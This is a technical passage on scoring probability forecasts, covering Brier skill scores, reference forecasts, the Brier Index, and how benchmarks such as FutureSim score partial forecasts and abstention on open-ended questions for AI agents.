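For example, suppose a forecaster thinks that each of the next three days has a 20% chance of rain, independently of the others. If all three days turn out dry or all three turn out wet, the sample base rate is a perfect forecast, so calculating the skill score would require dividing by zero. If the organizers throw out such cases, a score exists only when it rains on one or two of the three days, and given that, each day's chance of rain is 40%. The forecaster then does best by reporting 40% every day, twice what they believe.

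With ten days, the best report is about 19%, so hedging gains little. Murphy likewise found that the score for a whole collection of forecasts generally encourages only modest hedging, and that it is nearly strictly proper with about 100 or more forecasts. A later paper claimed that the Brier skill score was proper even with sample base rates, but Jolliffe and Stephenson reject the claim, as do Gneiting and Raftery.

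Another objection is that a base rate calculated from the same questions has the benefit of hindsight. No forecaster could have known that rate beforehand, and using it makes the reference look better than a real one would. The 20% and 30% rows in the table of Brier's forecasts show this effect, though it is small there.

### Subtracting the reference instead of dividing by it

Market prices are an awkward reference because they change from question to question and can be far from 50%. Dividing a forecaster's score by the market's score on each question therefore creates the same temptation as in the 20/80 example. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) solves this by subtracting instead. Its contest for AI agents uses yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, and an agent's "Alpha Score" is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the market price implies 60%, the agent says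 80% and the answer is "yes", the market's one-probability score is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the agent's Alpha Score is 0.12.

Using the market as the reference shifts the score of every possible report by the same amount, so honest reporting remains the best policy. An agent that copies the market scores exactly 0, which matters because copying is common. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, an article by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, reports that when the language model GPT-4.5 was given market prices with its questions, it submitted the exact price for 26 out of 122. With abstention as the reference, its score would have been respectable, but only because the market also scored well.

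Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, recommends the plain difference more generally, partly because the ratio is biased in small samples. Suppose two systems predict a quantity such as temperature, and their errors follow the same bell curve. A skill score based on squared errors should then average 0, but with ten predictions it averages −0.25. The reference sometimes has a very small error by luck, and dividing by that error can produce a very negative score that good luck for the other system cannot offset. Differences don't have this bias, and neither does the score against abstention, because its denominator is fixed at 1.

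Small differences between scores are hard to tell from luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a contest needs about 350 predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting an agent whose one-probability score is better than the market's by 0.02, and about four times as many if the advantage is 0.01.

Wheatcroft also objects that skill scores measure progress towards a perfect forecast, which is usually impossible. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) makes the related point that even the best forecast anyone could issue with the available information has an expected skill below 1. If the best available probabilities for an election are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their expected Brier score is 0.62, so the highest expected skill is 0.38 against abstention and only 0.07 against equal probabilities. Someone who sees a skill of 0.07 may think the forecast could be much improved,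 even though no better forecast was possible with the available information.

### False skill from mixing different base rates

A skill score can also be positive when the forecasts have no skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrate this with an imaginary planet with two small islands. Weather forecasting there is impossible, so forecasters can do no better than state how often each kind of weather occurs on their own island. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would rise above zero. When they pooled the islands and used the overall frequency as the reference, the forecasts appeared to have skill, and this apparent skill increased with the difference between the islands' climates.

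Suppose, for example, that it rains on 90% of days on one island and 10% on another, and the forecasters give those probabilities every day. Their Brier score is 0.18 on each island. Forecasting the local base rate gives the same score, so their skill relative to it is 0. But across both islands it rains half the time, and a reference forecast of 50% everywhere scores 0.50. Relative to that reference, the forecasters have a skill of 0.64 because they know which island they are forecasting for.

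A forecaster can also show skill against the overall rate just by knowing how the rate varies by topic. Among the 300 Kalshi questions, the answer was "yes" for 60% of those about companies but only 21% of those about elections. Forecasting each topic's own rate would have given a skill score of about 0.07 against the overall rate of 40%, more than the best model's 0.057. Part of that 0.07 is hindsight, since several topics had fewer than ten questions and their rates partly reflect chance. Still, a skill of 0.057 may reflect little more than knowing which topics tend to resolve "yes".

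Hamill and Juras suggest calculating skill separately for each group of forecasts with similar base rates, then averaging the results, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Another remedy is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as the temperature rising above each island's own median rather than above zero.

Using each group's own base rate as the reference forecast but still pooling the Brier scores solves only part of the problem. Suppose an event happens on 2% of days on one island and 26% on another, and the forecasters have a skill of 0 on the first and 0.8 on the second. Their average skill is 0.4, but the pooled skill score is 0.73, because the reference's Brier score is about ten times as large on the second island and dominates the total.

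The choice of reference forecast can change which forecaster ranks higher. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 questions about rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare-event questions perfectly and does no better than the base rate on the others. A second forecaster has no skill on the rare-event questions but lowers the one-probability score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15. Their overall average scores are about 0.125 and 0.10, so the second forecaster ranks higher, and it still does if skill is measured against abstention. If skill is instead measured against the base rate within each group and then averaged, the first forecaster ranks higher, with 0.5 to the second's 0.2.

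Neither ranking is right for every purpose. Averaging skill by group gives rare events more weight, but it also exaggerates small mistakes about them, because the base-rate forecast for a rare event has a very low Brier score. Using abstention as the reference never creates false skill when groups are mixed, because abstention gets the same score in every group. For the same reason, it doesn't adjust for how hard each group is to forecast. The two islands' forecasters get a skill score of 0.82 against abstention, even though their forecasts were worthless to anyone who knew the local climate.

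### Why unskilled forecasts get different scores

Meteorologists call a score equitable if every forecast made without skill has the same expected score, which can then serve as a natural zero. The Brier score isn't equitable. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always says 30% will average 0.42, one who always says 50% will average 0.50, and one who always says 0% will average 0.60. None of them distinguishes wet days from dry ones, but their skill scores relative to the base-rate forecast are 0, −0.19 and −0.43.

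No strictly proper score can be equitable, because an equitable score gives all constant forecasts the same expected score. If the forecaster's belief is the base rate, strict propriety requires that reporting the base rate has a better expected score than reporting anything else, including any other constant forecast.

Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude more broadly that a score cannot be both proper and equitable. For a yes-or-no event, let L₁(p) be the penalty for reporting p when the event happens and L₀(p) the penalty when it doesn't. If the score is proper, a forecaster who believes p must not gain by slightly changing the report. The ratio of the two slopes, L₀′(p) ÷ L₁′(p), must therefore be −p ÷ (1 − p), which changes with p. If the score is equitable, the expected penalty must be the same for every constant report when the event happens at its base rate π. The ratio must then be −π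 ÷ (1 − π), whatever p is.

Their proof covers scores that average a separate score for each question, so it doesn't strictly cover a skill score that uses the sample base rate. They expect the same result to hold there. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) adds the qualification that some scores are both proper and equitable, though not strictly proper.

A simple rule shows how this is possible. Where the base rate of rain is 30%, any forecast above 30% scores 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't, and any other forecast scores 0. All constant forecasts then average 0, and no forecaster can gain by misreporting a belief. The slopes of the score are zero except at the jump at 30%, so Jolliffe and Stephenson's argument doesn't apply. But a forecast of 31% always gets the same score as one of 99%, so the rule gives forecasters no reason to be precise.

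Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that propriety matters more than equitability, which they consider largely irrelevant for probability forecasts. Skill then has no single absolute benchmark, and a system can have negative skill against base rates but positive skill against random probabilities. They suggest either requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled forecast available or publishing the scores of competing systems without using the word "skill".

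### The Brier Index

Another way to make Brier scores readable is to change the scale without bringing in a reference forecast. In 2026 Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index for ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people on yes-or-no questions. The formula uses the one-probability Brier score:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

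The index is 100% for perfect forecasts, 50% for answering 50% every time, and 0% for complete certainty in the wrong answers. The square root undoes the squaring, so the result is in units of probability. When the index was introduced, "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6%. The best AI systems had 0.103 and 67.9%. An index of 70.6% means that the forecaster did as well as someone who gave the correct answer a probability of 70.6% every time, not that 70.6% of the answers were right.

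On yes-or-no questions, the score against abstention, like the index, is 0.5 for answering 50% and 1 for a perfect forecast, but its lowest value is −1. The two scales differ between these points, so Brier's ten forecasts score 0.81 against abstention but about 69% on the index.

Unlike a constant reference, the square root can reward exaggeration, because for a single question it makes the index the same as the linear score. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks Brier scores in the same order, but they withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026 after readers objected. In their example with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best report is already very close to 70%. ForecastBench also averages the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before taking the root, so the root doesn't change the ranking of the systems.

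Conclusions that depend on distances between scores can still change. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best AI results over time to estimate when AI would catch up with the superforecasters. The estimate was March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the index. The gap between AI and superforecasters also looks smaller on the index. On market questions, superforecasters had an index of 80.3 and the best AI system had 75.8. Good Judgment converted these back into Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system's error was about 50% larger. With the superforecasters as the reference, the AI system's skill score would be about −0.5.

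## Abstention as the reference on open-ended questions

Abstention can serve as the reference forecast for any question because it doesn't require naming any possible answers. Equal probabilities can't serve as the reference for an open-ended question because it has no list of outcomes. Base rates don't help when the answer is a name that has never been the answer before.

### FutureSim's questions and formula

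In FutureSim, Goel and colleagues had AI agents forecast world events by answering 330 open-ended questions, such as "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?" A language model first wrote more than 10,000 questions from Al Jazeera articles. Goel and colleagues removed those that models could answer confidently from sources up to June 2025. They also removed those that models still got wrong in April 2026 with full web access, because the recorded answers might have been faulty. The remaining 330 questions closed between 1 January and 28 March 2026. On 229 of them, none of the four best models ended with the correct answer as its top choice.

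An agent can name up to five outcomes for each question, with probabilities that sum to 1 or less. If the sum is below 1, the agent has made a partial forecast, which leaves the rest of the probability for outcomes it did not name. Another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, then judges whether any named outcome means the same as the correct answer. The formula is

score against abstention = 1 − the sum of (p − o)²,

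where p is the stated probability of an outcome and o is 1 if the outcome is correct and 0 if it isn't. The sum covers every outcome the agent named, plus the correct answer if the agent did not name it. An unnamed correct answer has a p of 0, so it adds 1 to the sum.

Goel and colleagues illustrate the formula with two invented forecasts for the Super Bowl of February 2026, which the Seattle Seahawks won.

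| Forecast | Seahawks | Chiefs | Bills | 49ers | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.25 | not named | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.725 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.075 |

The first score is 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725. The second forecast also included the winner, but abstaining would have scored higher. As on a closed list, the score equals twice the probability of the correct answer minus the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum is 0.375 for both forecasts, so the difference of 0.8 between their scores comes entirely from the extra 0.4 of probability that the first forecast gave the Seahawks.

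If the sum left out a correct answer that the agent hadn't named, the score would reward the agent for omitting it. An agent that named nothing would get a perfect 1, because there would be nothing to subtract. An agent that gave the Chiefs 0.5 and named no other team would get 0.75, which is more than the first forecast got for making the Seahawks its favourite. Including the missing winner lowers both scores by 1, to 0 for abstaining and −0.25 for the wrong guess.

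Complete certainty in one wrong answer still scores −1, but an agent that divides the same probability evenly among five wrong answers scores −0.2.

### From one answer to several

FutureSim's formula extends an earlier score for forecasters who name only one answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used that score to train and test language models on questions generated from news. If a forecaster gives an answer a probability of q, the score is

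- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong.

A probability of 0.6 therefore earns 0.84 if the answer is correct and −0.36 if it is wrong. Chandak and colleagues derived the formula from Brier's by assuming that the forecaster gives every other answer a probability of 0. They then shifted the scale so that a probability of 0 always scores 0.

A few months earlier, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula as a training reward for language models that answer factual and mathematical questions. The model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that score. Rewarding only correctness would give the model no reason to report low confidence, while using only the squared difference would let it avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence.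 Under the combined reward, such an answer earns 0, the same as abstaining.

Damani and colleagues prove that, whatever answer the model gives, it does best under this reward by stating its true probability of being right. They also prove that the model does best by choosing the answer it thinks most likely, because stating a true probability of b earns an expected reward of b², which grows with b.

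The papers do not name these scores consistently. Damani and colleagues use "Brier score" only for the squared difference. Chandak and colleagues use it for the combined score, where higher is better. Goel and colleagues call their version for several outcomes the "Brier skill score".

A single answer leaves out much of what a forecaster believes. Someone who gives one candidate 0.4 and a strong rival 0.35 gets the same score as someone who gives that candidate 0.4 and has no idea who else might win. Damani and colleagues asked for one answer because listing and scoring every possible answer is usually impractical. Chandak and colleagues concede in a footnote that assuming zero probability for all other answers is "technically incorrect", and they left the use of several guesses to later work. FutureSim, by many of the same researchers, lets forecasters give several guesses.

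Asking for all the answers together also prevents a contradiction that can arise when a model gives them one at a time. Damani and colleagues had their models answer the same question repeatedly and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer could be right, so the total should have been at most 1. For the model trained with their reward, the total stayed close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but often exceeded 1 on other kinds. A FutureSim agent cannot submit such a forecast, because its probabilities must sum to at most 1.

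The score for several outcomes is the sum of their single-answer scores. In the first Super Bowl forecast, the Seahawks' probability adds 0.7975, the Chiefs' subtracts 0.0625 and the 49ers' subtracts 0.01, for a total of 0.725. In general, an outcome given probability p adds 2p − p² if it is correct and −p² if it isn't. An outcome the forecaster doesn't name adds nothing either way.

### Why honesty works for partial forecasts

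The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper works outcome by outcome, so it carries over to partial forecasts. If a forecaster believes an outcome has probability b and states p, the outcome contributes 2bp − p², or b² − (p − b)², to the expected score. Adding up over the named outcomes gives

expected score = sum of b² − sum of (p − b)².

This is the formula for a closed list, except that neither the beliefs nor the stated probabilities have to sum to 1. The forecaster's beliefs about unnamed outcomes don't appear in it, so someone who gives three candidates a combined chance of one half doesn't have to work out who might account for the other half.

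Goel and colleagues prove this result under two conditions. The list of named outcomes must be fixed, so the theorem covers the choice of probabilities for those names but not the choice of names. The named outcomes must also match the outcomes in the forecaster's beliefs one to one, which excludes duplicate names and overlapping answers.

Under the expected-score formula, naming an outcome and reporting the forecaster's true probability b for it raises the expected score by b². A forecaster with no limit on names should therefore list every outcome they consider possible. With a limit of five, they should name the five they think likeliest and report their true probability for each, without redistributing the probability of the omitted outcomes.

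Unlikely outcomes add very little to the expected score. An outcome with a 30% chance adds 0.09, as much as nine outcomes with a 10% chance each, and an outcome with a 1% chance adds only 0.0001. Chandak and colleagues argue that foresight often lies in predicting the unexpected, and they want open-ended questions to reward ideas nobody else had. But if only one forecaster thinks of the eventual winner, and gives that person a 5% chance, the forecaster earns less than 0.1. An unusual idea earns a large reward only when the forecaster also gives it a substantial probability.

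The limit on names matters most when the forecaster knows all the possible answers but has little idea which is right. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of the 32 NFL teams is equally likely to win the Super Bowl. If allowed to name all 32, the forecaster would score 1/32, or about 0.03, whichever team won. If the limit were five names, each given a probability of 1/32, the expected score would fall to about 0.005, and the forecaster would score slightly below 0 if one of the other 27 teams won.

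### Rescaling, "Other" and duplicate names

Adjusting probabilities to sum to 1 is a mistake on an open-ended question, though forecasters used to closed lists may feel they should. Metaculus has a button that makes this adjustment, which is useful for closed lists because they cover every outcome.

Suppose a forecaster believes that three candidates have chances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and that someone they haven't thought of will win half the time. Reporting these numbers has an expected score of 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.11. Scaling them up to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives

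2(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2) − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.44 − 0.44 = 0.

Doubling every probability reduces the expected gain to zero, whatever the original numbers are. If the named outcomes have a combined chance of less than one half, scaling their probabilities to sum to 1 more than doubles each one, so the forecaster should expect to score worse than by abstaining.

Giving the missing half to "Other" is even worse. The correct answer to an open-ended question is a particular name, which "Other" does not match, so any probability p placed on "Other" always lowers the score by p². In the example, giving it 0.5 lowers the expected score from 0.11 to −0.14. Goel and colleagues warned their agents in the instructions that "Unknown", "TBD" and "Other" reduce the score. On a closed list, "someone else" can be correct because the question writer has defined it as an outcome.

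Such answers are harmless at a probability near zero. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the single-answer score alone, about 40% of its answers were "Unknown" with almost no confidence, which amounts to abstaining.

"Nothing will happen" is a different case, because it can be true. The FutureSim agent DeepSeek V4 Pro often put probability on answers such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score. A forecaster who is asked in advance who will fill a post may reasonably think that nobody will. But FutureSim's questions come from articles that report an answer, so a forecaster who knows this should give "no new appointment" a much lower probability.

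Duplicate names violate the condition that outcomes match one to one. For example, a forecaster who believes the Seahawks have a 60% chance might split it between "Seahawks" and "Seattle".

| Report | Score if they win | Score if they lose | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name at 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two names at 0.3, one accepted as correct | 0.42 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| Two names at 0.3, both accepted as correct | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.06 |

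Splitting the probability between two names lowers the score even if the language model that judges the answers marks both as correct. Each correct name has a probability of only 0.3, so the formula subtracts 0.7² twice. Adding the single-answer scores would give 1.02, which is higher than the score of a perfect forecast. The two methods agree only when at most one named outcome counts as correct.

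Forecasters also face the opposite temptation, to answer vaguely. "A European country" is at least as likely to be right as "Germany", so if the judge accepted both, the vaguer answer could have a higher expected score. The formula doesn't prevent this, so the judge has to. Chandak and colleagues told their judge to match answers strictly while allowing for common aliases.

Judges also make mistakes. Chandak and colleagues used one language model to judge answers in training and another in testing. The two agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found them accurate at least 95% of the time. Because of these mistakes, a forecaster does best by stating the probability that the judge will accept the answer. If a judge's only mistake were to reject one correct answer in ten, a forecaster who was 60% sure would do best by stating 54%.

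### The score as profit from bets

Each outcome's score is also the profit from a series of bets. Suppose a bookmaker offers 100 tickets that each pay $1 if the Seahawks win. The cheapest costs half a cent, the next 1.5 cents, and so on up to 99.5 cents. A forecaster who gives the Seahawks a 55% chance buys the 55 tickets that cost less than 55 cents, for a total of about $15.13. If the Seahawks win, the tickets pay $55, for a profit of about $39.87. Otherwise, the forecaster loses the $15.13.

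Twice the average profit per ticket offered is 0.7975 in the first case and −0.3025 in the second, which is what the Seahawks contribute to the score in each case. With a ticket at every possible price, a forecaster who states p receives p if the outcome occurs and pays p²/2 whether or not it does. Doubling the profit gives 2p − p² if the outcome occurs and −p² if it doesn't. The full score is the sum of these doubled profits over all the named outcomes. A forecaster who abstains buys no tickets and scores 0.

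The bets show why forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 55% expects to gain from a ticket priced at 50 cents and to lose on one priced at 60 cents. If they state 65%, they also buy ten tickets priced above what they think the tickets are worth, and if they state 45%, they pass up ten priced below it. A small misreport loses little money on average because the tickets it affects are priced close to their expected value.

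The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that weighted collections of such bets produce almost every proper score for a yes-or-no event. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains the result in terms of the decisions a person expects to face. Different weights on the prices produce different scores, and the Brier score gives all prices equal weight. It therefore suits someone who will be offered a bet that pays $2 at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2, which is where the factor of two comes from.

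The bets don't have to involve money. In Levinstein's example, Alice must decide whether to take an umbrella. She loses 4 units of comfort if she gets wet, 2 if she carries the umbrella and it stays dry, and 1 if she carries it and it rains. She should take it if she thinks the chance of rain is above 40%, so her choice is like deciding whether to buy a ticket priced at 40 cents. A more accurate probability helps her because it is more likely to be on the right side of that threshold.

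Levinstein measures the loss compared with someone who knows the answer in advance. If the Seahawks win, the forecaster who stated 55% has missed the profit on the 45 most expensive tickets. If they lose, the forecaster has lost the money spent on the other 55. The Brier score is the sum of these losses over all the outcomes. The score against abstention covers the same bets but measures the gain compared with someone who bought nothing.

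Weighting the outcomes equally is also a choice. Levinstein argues that people should give more weight to propositions they are more likely to act on. Rain matters more to most people than whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. A company with a factory in one country might care far more about some answers to an open-ended question than about others. Giving the outcomes fixed positive weights would keep the score strictly proper but could change which five names are best to list.

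### When abstaining makes sense

On a closed list, a forecaster who abstains always gives up points. With three candidates, one of whom must win, giving each a probability of ⅓ earns a score of ⅓ whoever wins, while abstaining scores 0. In terms of the bets, the forecaster buys a ticket on each candidate at every price below 33 cents. Each set of three tickets costs less than $1 and pays $1.

In *Accuracy and Coherence*, the philosopher Joyce says that one set of beliefs dominates another if it has a better score whichever outcome occurs. Anyone who accepts the score as the right measure must then regard the dominated beliefs as irrational. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under the Brier score, any set of probabilities that breaks the laws of probability is dominated by one that obeys them, and no set that obeys them is dominated. *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* notes that later work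 extended this theorem to a large class of strictly proper scores.

If a partial forecast on a closed list of K outcomes sums to s, adding (1 − s)/K to each probability improves the score by (1 − s)²/K, whichever outcome occurs. For an abstention, s is 0, so the gain is 1/K. For probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on a closed list of three, the adjustment adds about 0.17 to each and improves the score by about 0.08. Scaling them up to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead can lower the score, which falls from 0.09 to −0.04 if the second or third candidate wins.

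This dominance depends on squaring the gaps. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three outcomes in which the penalty adds up the sizes of the gaps without squaring them. Giving each outcome ⅓ then results in a penalty of 4/3 whichever occurs, while giving each zero results in a penalty of only 1, so abstention would dominate the even split. Joyce shows that, under the same penalty, someone certain that none of a fair die's six faces will come up always does better than someone who gives each face one chance in six. Joyce treats this as a reason to reject the penalty.

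No forecast dominates abstention on an open-ended question, because the correct answer may be one that nobody named. In that case, abstaining scores 0, and every forecast that gave a positive probability to a named outcome scores less than 0. De Finetti's theorem is still true here, but it is no longer an argument against abstaining, because giving every named outcome a probability of zero breaks no law of probability when "none of these" is a possible answer.

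A forecaster who abstains may have no opinion, or may not have looked at the question. But leaving a candidate out has the same effect on the score as giving them a probability of zero, so the score can't distinguish ignorance from certainty that the candidate will lose.

Naming an outcome at the probability b that the forecaster believes it has adds b² to their expected score, so it never lowers that score. The actual score can still be negative. The forecaster with beliefs of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 expects a score of 0.11, but also believes there is a 50% chance that none of the three outcomes wins, which would give a score of −0.11. Someone who needs to avoid a negative score on that one question therefore has a reason to abstain.

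Forecasters who don't trust their own probabilities have a better reason to abstain. If an outcome occurs with frequency b and the forecaster states p, it adds 2bp − p² to the score on average, which is positive only if p is less than 2b. Someone who gives 50% to answers that turn out right 20% of the time averages −0.05 and would do better to abstain. Saying 20% would score higher still, but they would have to know how overconfident they are.

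### Skipped questions

A test that lets forecasters skip questions needs a score for the skipped ones. FutureSim scores them 0 and averages over all 330 questions. Goel and colleagues chose this rule partly so that the set of questions can grow, and they point out that people also have to choose which tasks to focus on. Under this rule, forecasters can expect to raise their total by answering any question on which they have an honest opinion, so their only reason to skip one is to save effort.

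Averaging only the questions a forecaster answered would reward them for picking easy ones. Suppose a test has ten questions. The forecaster is 90% sure of the answer to one, and their best guess on each of the other nine has a 30% chance of being right. If they name one answer per question and report their honest probability for it, their expected score is 0.81 on the easy question and 0.09 on each hard one.

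| Questions answered | Average over all ten | Average over those answered |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Only the easy one | 0.081 | 0.81 |

Under FutureSim's rule, answering everything doubles the expected average. If only answered questions counted, skipping the hard ones would make the same forecaster look five times as good. Strict propriety would not prevent this, because it only ensures that honest probabilities are best on each question the forecaster answers.

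Scoring skipped questions as 0 is more generous on open-ended questions than on closed lists. On a yes-or-no question, skipping gives up the 0.5 that anyone can get by answering 50%. On an open-ended question, a poorly calibrated agent can raise its average by skipping the questions where it is most overconfident. The FutureSim agents that scored below 0 would have scored higher by skipping every question.

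Question selection played a small part in FutureSim. Four of the five agents forecast every question, while the fifth, Qwen3.6 Plus, forecast only 36.7% of them. Goel and colleagues checked the effect of selection in a separate experiment, in which every agent started from the same initial forecasts and could then revise them. On the 46 questions that every agent revised, the ranking matched the one for the full set, but scores rose much faster. Goel and colleagues suggest that strong new evidence had probably appeared on those questions, prompting every agent to revise.

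## How the score rewards calibration

An agent can average below 0 on open-ended questions even if it knows as much as its rivals. An agent with no idea of the answer can avoid losing points by abstaining or stating very low probabilities. Agents lose points when they state probabilities far above how often the outcomes they name occur. To measure that loss separately from a lack of knowledge, analysts split the average Brier score into parts.

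### Murphy's decomposition

Allan Murphy published the standard split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). It starts by sorting forecasts into groups that state the same probabilities and counting how often each outcome occurred in each group. Then

average Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the frequencies observed in the group, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared distance between the group's frequencies and the overall base rates, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the Brier score of the base-rate forecast, so it depends only on the outcomes. Meteorologists call miscalibration "reliability", which is confusing because a larger value is worse.

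The split into miscalibration, uncertainty and resolution can be derived as follows. Suppose that, within one group, the forecaster states probability p for an outcome that occurs in a share h of the cases. The squared gap is (1 − p)² when the outcome occurs and p² when it does not, so it averages (p − h)² + h(1 − h). The first term is miscalibration, and the second does not depend on p. If the outcome's overall base rate is π, the average of h(1 − h) over all forecasts is π(1 − π), the uncertainty, minus the variance of h, the resolution.

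Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through an example with 64 yes-or-no forecasts. The table converts the example to Brier's original scale, so the distances include both "yes" and "no".

| Stated chance of "yes" | Forecasts | "Yes" outcomes | Observed frequency | Squared distance from stated | Squared distance from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
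| 0.25 | 16 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.008 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.330 |
| All | 64 | 30 | 0.47 | 0.023 | 0.123 |

The uncertainty is 0.498, so the average Brier score is 0.023 − 0.123 + 0.498 = 0.398. For the score against abstention, the signs reverse:

score against abstention = (1 − uncertainty) + resolution − miscalibration = 0.502 + 0.123 − 0.023 = 0.602.

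*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* points out that each term is a difference between scores that someone could have received. Stating the base rate every time would have scored 0.502, and stating each group's observed frequency would have scored 0.625. The forecaster's own numbers scored 0.602. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate only if resolution exceeds miscalibration. The skill relative to the base rate is (0.123 − 0.023) ÷ 0.498, or 0.20.

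About two thirds of the miscalibration comes from the eight forecasts of 0%, two of which preceded a "yes". The three middle groups add less than 0.004. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.020 of miscalibration from groups of those sizes, because observed frequencies vary by chance. So in this example, only the claims of certainty are evidence of miscalibration. This chance variation is one reason Merkle and Hartman warn that Murphy's components are biased estimates of their long-run values.

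Forecasters also rarely repeat exactly the same probability often enough to form a group, so analysts usually sort forecasts into ranges, such as 0 to 20%. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that this adds two terms to Murphy's three. One measures how much the forecasts vary within a range, and the other measures whether the event happens more often after the higher forecasts in a range. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With only a few ranges, Murphy's three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the Brier score.

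Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score splits in the same way as the Brier score for any finite number of outcomes, extending a 1982 result for yes-or-no events. In place of the squared distance, each score has its own measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Under all of them, miscalibration worsens the score and resolution improves it.

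### The factor-of-two rule

Open-ended questions have no common list of outcomes, so there are no base rates from which to compute uncertainty. One can still sort the named outcomes by their stated probabilities. In one FutureSim forecast that Goel and colleagues published, GPT 5.5 gave Balendra Shah a 0.34 chance of becoming Nepal's prime minister, gave four others 0.18, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, and left 0.23 for people it didn't name. Shah took office, so the forecast scored 0.51. One would need to know how often the outcomes that GPT 5.5 rated at about 34% came true to judge whether 0.34 was well calibrated.

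If the outcomes stated at p occur with frequency h, each adds on average

2hp − p² = h² − (p − h)².

The h² term is what each outcome would add to the score, on average, if the forecaster stated the observed frequency h, and (p − h)² is the miscalibration penalty for stating p instead. If outcomes given a probability of 0.8 occur 30% of the time, each adds an average of 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16. Stating 0.3 for them would add an average of 0.09 each.

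An outcome's contribution is negative whenever its stated probability, p, is more than twice the frequency with which it occurs, h. To avoid losing points, an outcome stated at 0.8 must occur at least 40% of the time, and one stated at 0.1 at least 5% of the time. A forecaster can therefore overstate an outcome's probability by anything less than a factor of two and still gain from naming it.

Underconfidence never produces a negative average score. For an outcome that occurs 30% of the time, calibrated forecasts of 0.3 average 0.09. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 both average 0.05, because both miss by 0.2. Lowering the forecast all the way to 0 only reduces the average to 0, whereas raising it to 1 reduces the average to −0.40.

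In an invented example, an agent answers 100 questions, each time giving a probability of 0.6 to its favourite answer and 0.2 to its second guess. The favourite is right on 40 questions and the second guess on 10. The favourites add an average of 0.12 per question to the score, and the second guesses add nothing because 0.2 is exactly twice the rate at which they are right. Stating the actual frequencies, 0.4 and 0.1, would have raised the average score from 0.12 to 0.17, so a positive average doesn't prove that an agent is calibrated.

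When a forecaster names one answer per question, the formula again has three terms. The average of h² is the square of the average h, which is the forecaster's accuracy, plus the variance of h across the groups. This variance measures how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, so

average score = accuracy² + resolution − miscalibration.

Equally accurate forecasters can earn different scores, depending on the probabilities they give their chosen answers. A forecaster who is right on 25% of questions averages 0.0625 by stating 25% every time. If the forecaster knows exactly which answers are right, and gives those 100% and the others zero, the average rises to 0.25. Stating 100% every time lowers it to −0.50.

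### What a negative average means

For a calibrated forecaster, p equals h in every group, so the average score is the sum of the h² terms, which cannot be negative. An average clearly below 0 therefore means the forecaster is miscalibrated, specifically overconfident about at least some outcomes.

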